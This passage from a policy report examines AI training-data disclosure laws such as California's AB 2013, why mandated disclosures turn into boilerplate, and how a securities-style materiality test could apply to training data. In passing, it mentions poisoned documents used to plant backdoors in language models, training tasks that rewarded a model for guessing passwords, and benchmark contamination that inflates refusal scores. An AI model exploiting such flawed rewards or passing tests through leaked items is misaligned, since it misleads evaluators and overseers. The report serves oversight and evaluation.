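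xAI, now called SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The law remains in force in the meantime. The appeal concerns only the injunction, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports concern among legal experts that a broad ruling for strict scrutiny could threaten other AI disclosure laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

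xAI's best precedent is a case that Musk's social media company, X, won in the same court in 2024. The court rejected a California requirement that platforms explain how they moderated certain controversial kinds of content. It reasoned that a company's existing policies may be commercial speech, but that its "opinions about and reasons for those policies" are different. xAI argues that two of AB 2013's topics likewise ask for reasons: how the datasets serve the system's purpose, and why the developer cleaned them. It also sees the law as an attempt to influence what its models say by targeting supposedly biased data.

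Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit, replied in a brief for a coalition supporting the state. The brief compares the summaries to ingredient labels and says that cleaning data is uncontroversial for developers. It argues that bias is often a technical fault. For example, a traffic model trained only on weekday commutes will be wrong about weekends, and a medical model trained only on older patients may miss disease in younger ones.

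That reply works well for traffic data and for filters that remove virus protocols. It is less convincing for a filter that removes political or offensive text, because a company's reasons for using it could reveal the company's views on contested subjects. A filter's purpose is one of the most useful disclosures for someone investigating dangerous capabilities or bias, and also one of the most open to a free-speech challenge.

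California's lawyers argue that the summaries help people compare systems and understand where a model's biases or limitations might come from, and that xAI still hasn't named a secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief from free-speech advocates who also favour the more lenient test. They argue that accurate product information serves the public's interests as listeners and that the law doesn't appear to unduly burden xAI's own speech.

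Other supporters focus on risk. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, writes in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing some kinds of training data is probably the best way to keep a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done this unless the developer discloses its data. CAIDP also joined AI researchers in a brief. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they warn in it that benchmark contamination can be hidden when training data is undisclosed.

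These are good arguments for disclosure, but the disclosures so far don't provide the promised information. OpenAI's summary doesn't reveal whether the company removed weapons-related text or test questions. The coalition argues in its brief that AB 2013 would help parents learn whether a chatbot trained on datasets known to contain child abuse images, but parents would need the dataset's name and version, and OpenAI names no datasets.

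### How much detail a court might allow

Vaguer summaries make it easier for California to argue that they harm nobody. The coalition notes that developers already publish similar information in model cards, and that xAI has stayed in business since publishing its own disclosure. But under the intermediate test the state must also show that the law directly advances its interest, and xAI can argue that such vague summaries are useless. If California required a list of every licensed dataset, it could prove the benefit much more easily, but xAI would have a stronger trade-secret claim and a better argument that the law goes too far.

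Under the more lenient test, a modest benefit might be enough to uphold the law. But a win for California wouldn't make the summaries more informative, because developers would still choose how much to write.

The Ninth Circuit has also ruled on California's climate disclosure rules. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the court decided in November 2026 that the state can make companies report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It temporarily blocked the requirements to report indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers, and climate-related financial risk. The reports it allowed draw mainly on a company's own measurements and energy bills, while the blocked ones depend more on other companies' data or on predictions.

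If the court divided AB 2013 in a similar way, the requirements to disclose a corpus's size, its collection dates and the names of public datasets would probably survive, because the developer has these facts in its own records. The requirement to give reasons for a filter would be more likely to be blocked, and so might any requirement to disclose how a vendor obtained its data. Losing the questions about purpose would mainly hurt people investigating bias and dangerous capabilities. The comparison with the climate ruling is loose, because emissions figures are rarely trade secrets and a company's reasons for filtering are not forecasts. But the ruling shows that the court can block part of a disclosure scheme and leave the rest in force.

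At the November hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. xAI (2026) had raised the same concern in March, arguing in a US Supreme Court brief in another case that the Ninth Circuit's approach to compelled speech has "no limiting principle". AB 2013 makes the question hard to answer because its list of required disclosures is open-ended and it doesn't define how much detail is enough. A future law could instead require a short, closed list of facts, so that developers would know when they had disclosed enough. The list could consist of the name and version of each public dataset, the last collection date for each training stage, and the benchmarks whose questions the developer searched for. These facts would be useful to an evaluator and are unlikely to be worth much to a competitor.

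## Why mandated disclosures become boilerplate

OpenAI's statement that some of its data "may include" personal information is boilerplate, text so general that it would fit any company in any year. For decades, governments have required companies to publish information about their risks, ingredients, suppliers and pollution, and much of what companies publish is boilerplate too. A few of these rules have produced information that people use, and how those rules differ from the rest suggests what a training data law would need.

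### How vague wording spreads

Suppose a developer's lawyer is choosing between two drafts of a training data summary. One names a collection of scanned books, and the other refers only to "publicly available text". A publisher could use the first draft in a lawsuit and a competitor could learn from it, but neither could do much with the second. The lawyer will choose the second unless being vague would hurt the developer more than being specific.

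In California, the penalties for inadequate disclosure probably don't outweigh the legal risks of naming sources. Shen and colleagues put the civil penalty under the state's Unfair Competition Law at no more than $2,500 per violation. A private person can sue only after losing money because of the missing disclosure, and can win only restitution or a court order. A developer that names its sources may invite copyright or privacy claims.

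Vague wording also carries some risk. In 2015 shareholders sued the furniture retailer Wayfair for discussing competition without naming its competitor Overstock. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) mentions the case in support of more specific wording. But once a company has used a sentence for a year without a lawsuit or a complaint from a regulator, reusing it is the safest choice, and other companies can copy it for the same reason.

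Disclosures also get longer over time, because adding a warning feels safer than deleting one. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) cites earlier research which found that companies facing a high risk of lawsuits revised their warnings more than others did, but left the old warnings in place when the risk fell.

As a disclosure gets longer, fewer people read it closely, and those who do usually can't check whether it is true, so a company gains nothing by being more specific the next year.

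### Longer annual reports with less in them

The best evidence comes from the 10-K, the annual report that US public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, analysed 75,991 of these reports from 10,452 companies, covering 1996 to 2013. They measured three kinds of repetition by counting the words in sentences that met a test:

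| Kind of repetition | Which sentences count | Share of the median report |
|---|---|---|
| Within the report | Those that appear word for word elsewhere in it | 6% |
| Across companies | Those with a four-word phrase that at least 75% of companies used that year | 29% |
| From year to year | Those with an eight-word phrase from the company's previous report | 67% |

The median annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. Text shared across companies or carried over from the previous year grew faster, roughly tripling. Names, dates and figures made up a smaller share of the text.

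Three subjects accounted for virtually all of the growth: risk factors, internal financial controls, and fair value (estimates of what assets would sell for). New rules had expanded what companies had to disclose about each. Since 2005, for example, the SEC has required companies to describe their most significant risks in a separate section. Companies with the most volatile share prices had already been describing their risks. Those with the least volatile prices, and so the least to report, added much more text in response to the rule, and their text was more generic and repetitive.

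The fair value rule worked better. Companies with many intangible assets, such as patents and brands, increased their disclosure by more than twice as much as companies with few. Dyer and colleagues think companies had more freedom under this rule to tailor the text to what mattered for them. A rule that makes every developer discuss every topic, as AB 2013 does, encourages the kind of boilerplate that the risk rule produced.

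These measures count phrases, but a repeated phrase can still be useful. For example, a company's description of its main product may stay accurate for ten years. Dyer and colleagues did not test whether the reports had become less informative, and Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, advises caution about drawing strong conclusions from any one of their findings.

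### Whether readers notice specific wording

Hope and colleagues tested whether investors respond to specific risk disclosures. They measured specificity by counting the names of people, places and organisations, along with percentages, sums of money, dates and times, and dividing the total by the number of words. Their example, "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply", scores 0.22 because two of its nine words are such names. A version that mentions only "one supplier" and a "geographic segment" scores zero. The average risk section scored 0.054, lower than the rest of the report.

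The researchers compared these scores with share prices for 14,865 annual reports filed from 2006 to 2011. Prices moved more in the three days around filing when the risk section was more specific. The effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity was associated with an extra movement of 0.08 percentage points, when the average movement was 4%. Companies that write more specific risk sections might also have more volatile shares anyway. To test this, the researchers gave each company's 2001–2004 reports, which had no required risk section, the specificity score from its 2006 report. The scores did not predict price movements around the earlier filings, which makes this explanation less likely.

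Specific wording also seemed to help professional analysts. Morgan Stanley's analysts publish an optimistic and a pessimistic price forecast alongside their main one. If they understand a company's risks, the range between those two should be wider when the main forecast has larger errors. In a sample of 627 cases, this was true only for companies with highly specific risk sections.

Companies that spent more on research relative to their size wrote less specific risk sections, probably because they had more to hide from competitors. By that measure, AI developers are among the companies most likely to be vague. SEC staff do object to vague descriptions, and told the building-materials company Eagle Materials that one of its risk descriptions was "too broad and generic". But the reports as a whole still became less specific over the years that Dyer and colleagues studied.

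Boilerplate can be informative when it changes. In its report for 2008, the medical company Baxter warned that its Colleague infusion pump might lead to "additional charges". In the next year's report, Baxter changed this to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". Baxter filed that report in February 2010, and its share price barely moved. In late April and early May, news broke of tighter regulation and a recall of the pump, and the price fell by more than 20% in two weeks.

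Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern across US public companies from 1995 to 2014. They compared each report with the company's report from a year earlier, then tracked share prices. Companies that had changed their wording least outperformed those that had changed it most by 0.34 to 0.58 percentage points a month, after adjusting for standard risk factors. The gap reached 1.88 points a month when they compared only the risk sections. Prices did not react when the companies filed the reports, so most investors had apparently missed the changes.

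One reason may be that few people read the reports. According to research that Cohen and colleagues cite, investors download the average annual report from the SEC's website only about 28 times immediately after filing, although some read it through other services. The price gap was smaller when more investors downloaded both the new report and the previous one.

The two studies suggest that investors respond quickly, though weakly, to names and figures in a document, but often miss information they can find only by comparing two documents. Outsiders who read training data summaries should therefore keep every version. A developer that replaces "public data" with "public and licensed data" has disclosed something new, but readers who don't have the old version will not notice.

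### What companies write about AI risks

Companies' statements about AI have followed the same course within a few years. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2025) searched more than 30,000 US annual reports and found that the share of companies mentioning AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. About a quarter of all companies listed AI as a risk but did not mention it when describing their business.

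The researchers also read the AI risk statements of 50 companies, including Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Generic wording was common, and none of the companies disclosed dangerous AI capabilities as a risk. Large technology companies tended to attribute harms to other people's misuse of AI rather than to their own systems. The researchers did not measure how much of the text was boilerplate.

Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, did, using 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. A language model found the passages about AI and rated each on a three-point scale. The paper gives an example of each rating:

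| Rating | Example |
|---|---|
| Boilerplate | AI "is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" |
| Moderate | AI regulation "may affect our compliance obligations" |
| Substantive | The company spent £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU AI Act by a stated date |

The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. The researchers classed the risk disclosure as substantive in only 4.3% of the 2025 reports, about one in ten of those that mentioned the risk. That figure may be slightly too low, because each report received the rating that most of its passages had, so a report with one detailed passage and three generic ones would count as boilerplate. Across all the years, just seven reports described harm that AI had already caused.

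### Conflict minerals and modern slavery

The closest precedent for disclosing where training data came from is a US rule on minerals. Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo have profited from mines that produce tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and an SEC rule of 2012, public companies whose products need these metals must ask where the metals came from. If they may have come from Congo or a neighbouring country, the company must investigate its supply chain and publish a report.

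The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed a sample of the first reports, filed in 2014. It estimated that 67% of the companies that had investigated their supply chains could not determine whether the minerals came from the region. None could determine whether their minerals had financed armed groups.

Tracing ore to its mine resembles tracing a web page through several datasets. Ore from many mines passes through traders to a smelter, where it mixes and loses any visible sign of its origin. Tracing improved somewhat once companies began asking where their minerals came from. The GAO estimated that 49% of companies could determine from their initial inquiries in 2015 whether the minerals came from the region, up from 30% the year before. Industry schemes also began auditing smelters, because a few hundred smelters are easier to check than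 thousands of mines. Large crawls and dataset hosts could be similar places to check training data. But in 2024 the GAO reported that peace and security in Congo had not improved with the rule, so better tracing had not achieved the law's purpose.

The SEC's conflict minerals rule originally required some companies to state that their products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free". In 2014 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that this requirement violated the First Amendment because it made companies tell consumers that their products were ethically tainted, and the court confirmed its decision in 2015. Companies still had to file factual reports, but the ruling removed the one statement an ordinary shopper could have understood at a glance. In 2017 SEC staff said they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that made only the initial inquiry, which weakened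 the incentive to investigate further.

Britain's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 requires even less. Companies with a turnover of at least £36 million that do business in Britain must publish a yearly statement on what they have done to keep slavery out of their supply chains. A company can comply by stating that it has done nothing. The Act sets no fine for failing to publish a statement, although the government can ask a court to order the company to publish one.

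The US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act presumes that goods from China's Xinjiang region involve forced labour and bars them from import unless the importer proves otherwise. Importers can therefore lose a shipment if their records are poor, whereas companies usually lose nothing by publishing a poor slavery statement.

### Nutrition labels and weak checking

Nutrition labels, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model, have a fixed format that lets shoppers compare two cereals in seconds, but the numbers may be wrong. Shen and colleagues recount that in 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, both later stopped using random samples to check them. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA obtained only two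 court injunctions over misleading labels.

Consumers can't fill the gap by suing under federal labelling law, but competitors have more scope to sue over labels. In 2014 the Supreme Court allowed the juice company POM Wonderful to sue Coca-Cola over the labelling of a pomegranate drink. A competitor can buy and test a drink, but an AI developer can't test a rival's statement about a corpus it has never seen. Agencies that employ many scientists failed to keep up with food labels, and Shen and colleagues point out that governments have few AI experts.

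Rules can also reward companies for disclosing too much. After the United States began requiring labels to list sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because overstating sesame was safer for companies than missing a trace. For the same reason, a developer is safe making a blanket statement about what its training data "may include".

### Hygiene grades and the Toxics Release Inventory

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, restaurants' income came to depend more on hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%. For years the grading policy was one of the most cited successes of mandatory disclosure.

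Ho (2012) questioned whether grading worked as well elsewhere. In San Diego nearly every restaurant had an A, so diners learned almost nothing from the grade. In New York a restaurant's score poorly predicted its next one, and the system drew inspectors away from worse offenders to re-inspect restaurants that wanted a better grade. In 2019 Ho and two colleagues re-examined the Los Angeles hospital data. They found that illness had fallen because a salmonella outbreak, which had raised illness across southern California before grading began, had ended. They found no evidence that the grades had reduced illness.

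A disclosure can change what people do without achieving its purpose. The finding that customers and restaurants responded to the grades still stands, but the best-known evidence of a health benefit probably reflects a coincidence.

The evidence of success is stronger for the Toxics Release Inventory. Under a 1986 law, US factories must report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they release. The government published the first figures in 1989, and newspapers used them to name the worst polluters. James Hamilton found that the share prices of companies that had reported releases fell on the day of publication. Over roughly the first decade, reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half.

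Researchers dispute how much of that fall was real. Other pollution laws took effect in the same period, and factories mostly estimate their own releases, so a new estimation method can lower the reported total without any change in actual emissions. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always show up in the measurements. A training data summary needs a similar independent check, such as access to the corpus for an outside assessor.

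### When disclosure works

The legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that mandated disclosure fails so regularly that lawmakers should mostly stop relying on it. Legislators like it because it costs the government little and few people oppose it. Each new form seems harmless, but together the forms contain far more than anyone has time to read. Most people ignore them or don't understand them. Shen and colleagues cite US home loans, where borrowers may face 50 different disclosure forms and predatory lending continues.

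Fung, Graham and Weil are more hopeful. They studied 18 disclosure policies and concluded that one can work if users receive the information in a form that fits a decision they are already making, and act differently because of it. Companies must then notice the change and respond as lawmakers intended. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window suits this well, because diners see it while choosing where to eat and can walk to the next restaurant.

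The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since most of the failures that Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe occur at the first step of this chain. Training data summaries also fail at that step if they are meant for ordinary consumers. They may fail at the second step too. As Shen and colleagues point out, if every good model learned from most of the public web, a buyer who objects to that has no alternative.

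Researchers and newspapers' lawyers are more promising readers than consumers. They will read a long technical document and know how to use it, so the argument against overloading consumers matters less. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for these intermediaries, who can explain them to everyone else. But intermediaries need details, and a "high-level summary" is too vague to help them, while still being too technical to interest most consumers.

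The record suggests that a useful disclosure requires numbers or names in a fixed format, a reader who can act on them, someone who checks them, and a penalty large enough to deter vagueness.

| Rule | Fixed format | Reader who acts | Checking | Cost of a poor disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk sections in US annual reports | No | Investors, often late | SEC staff query some text | Possible lawsuits |
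| Conflict minerals reports | Partly | Campaigners and some buyers | Little | Little since 2017 |
| Nutrition labels | Yes | Shoppers | Rare | Few court cases |
| Restaurant grades | Yes | Diners | Inspectors do the measuring | Lost customers |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Yes | Press, investors, neighbours | Limited; mostly company estimates | Bad publicity, and fines for not reporting |
| EU training data summaries | Partly | Rights holders and researchers | AI Office checks the form, not individual works | Large fines |
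| California's AB 2013 | No | Unclear | None so far | Up to $2,500 per violation |

Seven rules are too few to prove that these four conditions are enough, and the hygiene grades met all of them without clearly reducing illness. The conditions are more useful for explaining why rules fail. AB 2013 meets none of them properly, so its vague summaries are unsurprising. The EU's rule has a serious penalty, so developers have a reason to fill in every box, but checking is too weak to give them much reason to do it well.

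### Scoring training data summaries

The measures used on company filings could also show whether training data summaries are becoming boilerplate. For example, OpenAI's California summary includes the sentence "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." It contains no names, dates or figures, so its specificity is zero.

Now suppose OpenAI had written, "We also develop our systems using synthetic data that GPT-5.5 wrote in March 2026." (The date is invented.) Hope and colleagues' measure counts one item in these 14 words, the date, for a score of 1/14, or 0.07. It doesn't count "GPT-5.5", the most useful detail for a tester, because product names are not among its categories. It also wouldn't count "8 trillion tokens". A version for training data should also count the names of models, datasets and crawlers, version numbers, and quantities of data. The second sentence would then score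 2/14, or 0.14, and the first would still score zero.

Jaccard similarity, one of the measures Cohen and colleagues used, is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. The two sentences share eight of 14 distinct words, so their similarity is 0.57. A score of 1 would mean that they contained exactly the same words.

A passage can change in an important way and still get a high similarity score. If OpenAI's next summary read "using mostly synthetic data", the similarity to the original sentence would be 8/9, or 0.89, although "mostly" would reveal a great deal about how the company trains its models. Similarity scores are therefore best for finding passages that someone should read. With dozens of EU summaries now public, a program could compare each one with its previous version and highlight every change.

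The same program could look for boilerplate across developers by searching for four-word phrases that 75% of them share. It would first have to remove the template's questions, which every summary repeats. It should also count developers instead of summaries, or Microsoft's many similar documents would make its phrasing look like an industry standard.

Assessors who grade the EU summaries by hand can judge whether an answer fits the question, which specificity scores don't measure. The scores are also easy to inflate. A developer could list a thousand minor datasets and leave out the important one, or write "we may use Common Crawl", which includes a name but commits the company to nothing. A false figure also raises the score as much as a true one. In Hope and colleagues' test, specificity correlated at only 0.51 with accounting students' ratings, so it is a rough guide even for the documents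 it was designed for.

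## The materiality test from securities law

Specificity scores count names and figures, but a specific fact can still be trivial. US securities law uses a test called materiality to decide which facts are important enough that a company must not misstate them or misleadingly leave them out. Courts apply it in disputes where the company controls the information and investors have to make decisions without it. Outside evaluators are in much the same position as those investors.

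### What the courts have decided

The standard definition of materiality comes from the US Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC, and its nominees held five of the ten seats on TSC's board. The board approved a sale of TSC's assets to National, and the two companies sent shareholders a document recommending the deal. Northway, a shareholder, sued because the document left out several facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board.

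The appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because companies afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important when deciding how to vote. The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available, though it doesn't have to be enough to change the vote. TSC's shareholders already knew about National's stake, its five directors and their jobs at National. The Court therefore wouldn't rule that the chairmanship was so obviously important that Northway should win without a trial.

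*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended the test to events that may never happen. Basic, which supplied the steel industry, publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks. It then agreed to a takeover in December 1978, and shareholders who had already sold their stock sued. The company argued that talks become material only once the two sides agree on price and structure. The Court rejected this rule because it would exclude some facts that investors cared about, even though it was easy to follow. A court should instead weigh the probability of the event against its magnitude. A takeover matters so much to a small company that talks can be material even when they will probably fail.

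The Court also said that a company may have good reasons to keep merger talks quiet, but those reasons don't make the talks unimportant to investors.

In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected the company's argument that reports of a drug's side effects can't be material unless there are enough of them to be statistically significant. Matrixx's cold remedy, Zicam, brought in about 70% of its sales. According to the investors who sued, medical researchers had told Matrixx that some users had lost their sense of smell, and one doctor had seen ten such patients. Matrixx disclosed none of this while forecasting that revenue would rise by 50% and later by 80%. Cooley's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Line Test for Materiality* quotes the Court's reasoning that doctors and regulators act on evidence that isn't statistically significant, so reasonable investors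 sometimes would too. Courts have to consider the source, content and context of the reports.

Matrixx had also warned investors that product liability claims could harm its business, but it did not disclose that two customers had already sued. A developer makes a similar statement when it says its training data "may include" something it knows is there.

Accountants use a rule of thumb that treats an error of less than 5% as immaterial. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts this only as a first step. A smaller error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in a trend, earns managers a bonus or conceals an unlawful transaction. A deliberate misstatement is evidence of materiality, because managers presumably expected investors to care about the figure. The bulletin gives SEC staff's views and isn't binding. Thomson Reuters' *No need to change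 SEC guidance on materiality* (2024) reports that experts, including the bulletin's architect, thought it had held up well after 25 years.

A fact can be material without anyone having a duty to disclose it. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a subsidiary of Macquarie stored a high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a sulphur limit that ordinary oil of this type far exceeded, and Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its offering documents. Its share price fell 41% in 2018 when it announced that customers were renting less storage. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, under the part of the main anti-fraud rule at issue, investors can sue over a half-truth, which is a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out, but not over a pure omission, where a company says nothing. The SEC can still punish a company for leaving out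 something the agency's rules require.

### The SEC's 2026 review

In January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, ordered a review of Regulation S-K, which sets out many of the narrative disclosures public companies must make. National Law Review's *SEC Launches Comprehensive Review to Reform Regulation S-K* (2026) describes the review as a shift from itemised requirements to disclosure based on materiality.

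The definition of materiality hasn't changed, but Atkins (2026), in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, reads it narrowly. He argues that information must at least help investors judge their financial returns, and rejects "double materiality", which also counts a company's effects on society. He also thinks a "materiality overlay", which would let a company leave out any required item it considers immaterial, may be helpful. The SEC has since proposed shorter disclosures on executive pay, but Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that the existing rules apply until the agency adopts a final version.

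On Atkins's reading, securities law would give evaluators little information about training data. A listed company might have to tell investors about a data source that exposed it to a huge copyright claim. It probably wouldn't have to mention a filter that removed text in a dialect unless the filter hurt sales. To get that kind of information, evaluators would need a separate law with a similar test, based on what matters to evaluators instead of investors.

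### A materiality test for training data

The test could be adapted to training data by treating a fact as material if learning it would probably change a competent evaluator's assessment of the model, or their choice of tests, given everything already disclosed.

This standard is stricter than *TSC* in one respect, because under *TSC* a fact can be material without changing a shareholder's vote. Counting facts that change the choice of tests makes up for most of the difference, because an evaluator who takes a fact seriously but reaches the same conclusion will usually have tested something extra.

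The table applies the test to five facts and the four questions that evaluators ask.

| Fact | Contamination | Bias | Dangerous capabilities | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact number of tokens | No | No | Rarely | No |
| The version of a web crawl | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes |
| A benchmark is in the corpus | Yes | If it measures bias | If it measures hazards | No |
| A filter for hazardous text failed | No | No | Yes | No |
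| User chats are a source | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes |

The total number of training tokens is one of the least material facts a developer can disclose. An evaluator who knows that a corpus has more than 10 trillion tokens learns very little from being told that it has 14 trillion. An unexpectedly small number could matter, because it might mean that the model learned mostly from another model's output. The size of the data is still one of the most widely disclosed facts, because the EU and California both require developers to give it.

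A tester who knows which version of a web crawl a model was trained on can search the same pages for test questions, and the number found can differ greatly between versions. The version can also matter for bias, because the mix of state media in English web pages has changed greatly over the years. It matters less for dangerous capabilities, since any large crawl probably includes virology papers.

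A benchmark's presence in the training corpus is material if the developer reports a score on that benchmark, but the size of leak that matters varies. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator approves models that refuse at least 90% of harmful requests in a test, and a developer reports 91%. If a share c of the requests was in the training data and the model refuses all of those, its refusal rate on the other requests is (91% − c) / (1 − c).

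If 5% of the requests leaked, this rate is 90.5% and the model still passes. If the developer had reported 90.2% instead, the same leak would put the rate at 89.7% and the model would fail. The leak reverses the decision when the leaked share c is greater than (r − t) / (100% − t), where r is the reported rate and t is the pass mark. This threshold is 10% of the requests in the first case and 2% in the second. No fixed percentage would work for both, for the same reason that a small accounting error matters more when it turns a loss into a profit.

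An evaluator who learned of the leak would probably also rescore the model without the leaked requests, because doing so takes almost no effort. The leak would be material in both cases, since it changes the tests even where it doesn't change the result, but a leak of only one request out of 5,000 would not be material.

**A failed hazard filter.** Suppose a developer announces that it removed virology papers from its training data, then discovers that the filter missed most of them. The announcement is false or at best a half-truth, and an evaluator who relied on it would want to test the model's knowledge of viruses. The failure could be material even if nobody has shown that the model learned anything dangerous. *Basic* suggests weighing the chance that it did against the potential harm, which could be very large. *Matrixx* suggests that a few credible warning signs can be enough, without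 statistical proof. The failure would matter less if outside testers had already found that the model lacked the knowledge, even after fine-tuning.

A tester who learned that a model was trained on user chats would try to make it repeat users' personal details. If the product's terms of use already mention training on chats, a disclosure that only confirms this adds nothing to the total mix of information. The material facts are which products the chats came from, whether users had agreed, and whether the developer removed names and medical details. Chats can also contain test questions that evaluators have put to the chatbot.

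### Where AI laws already use the word

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the closest existing law. It bars developers of models trained with the most computing power from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how the developers manage it. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

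Anthropic had proposed something similar in July 2025, a few months before the state enacted SB 53. It suggested making it illegal for a developer to lie about complying with its own framework, partly so that existing whistleblower protections would cover employees who reported the lie.

SB 53's ban on false statements probably applies to a developer that promotes a virology filter it knows has failed, but not to one that never mentions filtering. *Macquarie* leaves the same gap in securities law, but the SEC also requires a long list of disclosures. SB 53 has no comparable list for training data. Few contamination, bias or provenance problems could kill 50 people, so the false-statement rule rarely applies to them.

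Unlike securities law, AB 2013 uses materiality to decide when a developer has to update its documentation. An update is required when the system changes materially, not when a change in the data would alter a reader's conclusions. A developer could replace a quarter of its corpus with text from a new supplier without having to update its documentation if the model performed about the same, although the replacement would be material to anyone tracing provenance.

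### Differences between investors and evaluators

A reasonable investor is easier to define than a competent evaluator. Atkins argues that investors share an interest in returns, whatever else they care about. Evaluators have no common aim. In the table, for example, a failed filter matters for only one of the four questions. A developer that had to disclose whatever "an evaluator" would find important could pick the least demanding evaluator. To prevent this, a law would have to name the questions and count a fact as material if it matters for any of them.

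Share prices also give courts some evidence of what investors found important. Matrixx's shares fell from $13.55 to $11.97 after a news agency reported that regulators were looking into Zicam. This evidence is imperfect, as Justice White showed in his partial dissent in *Basic*. He pointed out that the company's shares kept reaching record highs while it was denying merger talks, so many investors may not have believed the denials. Evaluators have no comparable evidence. The nearest substitute is to repeat an assessment with the new fact, for example by rescoring a benchmark without its leaked questions. That works well for contamination, but measuring the effect of a failed filter would require training a second model, and for provenance there is usually nothing to measure.

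The materiality test in securities law also depends on people to apply it. Auditors look for material errors in a company's accounts, the SEC can bring cases, and investors can sue. No auditor checks a training data summary, and private suits under AB 2013 would rarely succeed. A developer that wrongly judged a fact immaterial would probably never have to defend that decision.

The test can also fail when the company is very large. Georgiev (2019) argues that a matter must be bigger to count as material at a bigger company, so the largest companies can leave out things that are important in absolute terms, which Georgiev calls "materiality blindspots". Disclosure about training data has the same problem if developers judge a fact by the share of the data it concerns. The documents that Souly and colleagues used to create backdoors would fall far below any plausible percentage threshold. The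 size of the effect on the model is a better measure, although it is harder to determine.

Finally, developers may not know which facts matter. Before researchers discovered subliminal learning, a developer had little reason to disclose which model had written a list of random-looking numbers. Investors who sue for securities fraud must show that the company acted with a culpable state of mind, so honest ignorance is a defence. The same defence would be fair to AI developers, but it could reward them for not examining their data. Amazon's systems, by one account, were designed not to keep information about the content they scanned. A duty to disclose material facts would therefore need to include a duty to keep basic records and run basic searches.

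### Open standards and fixed templates

Lawmakers could require developers to disclose whatever is material, or give them a list of fields to fill in.

An open standard can cover problems that nobody foresaw. Anthropic's staff found computer-use tasks that rewarded guessing passwords, and the company described them in its system card even though no existing template has a field for faulty training tasks. But under an open standard, readers can't tell what an omission means. If a summary doesn't mention leaked test questions, the developer may have found none, considered them immaterial or never searched.

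A template makes blank answers easy to notice and lets readers compare developers' answers. But whoever writes the template has to guess in advance what will matter. The EU's template has a field for the number of images but none for hazard filters. The Court's objection in *Basic* to fixed lines applies here too, because any fixed list will include some trivia and miss some important facts.

In US securities law, Regulation S-K lists required items, and the SEC's Rule 12b-20 makes companies add any further material information needed to keep those items from being misleading. A training data law could follow this model, with a short list of required facts and a final field for anything else material to one of the four questions. A developer whose filter had failed would have to correct its answer about filtering, and one that had found faulty training tasks would describe them in the final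 field.

The final field could fill up with boilerplate, as the risk sections of annual reports have. Atkins complains that companies keep including disclosures just because their competitors do. It might help if developers listed only what they had found or what had already happened, which would exclude sentences about what the data "may" contain. The threshold should also stay at what an evaluator *would* probably act on, because the lower "might" standard that the Court rejected in *TSC* encourages padding. A good-faith defence like the one in SB 53 would also reduce the pressure to list everything.

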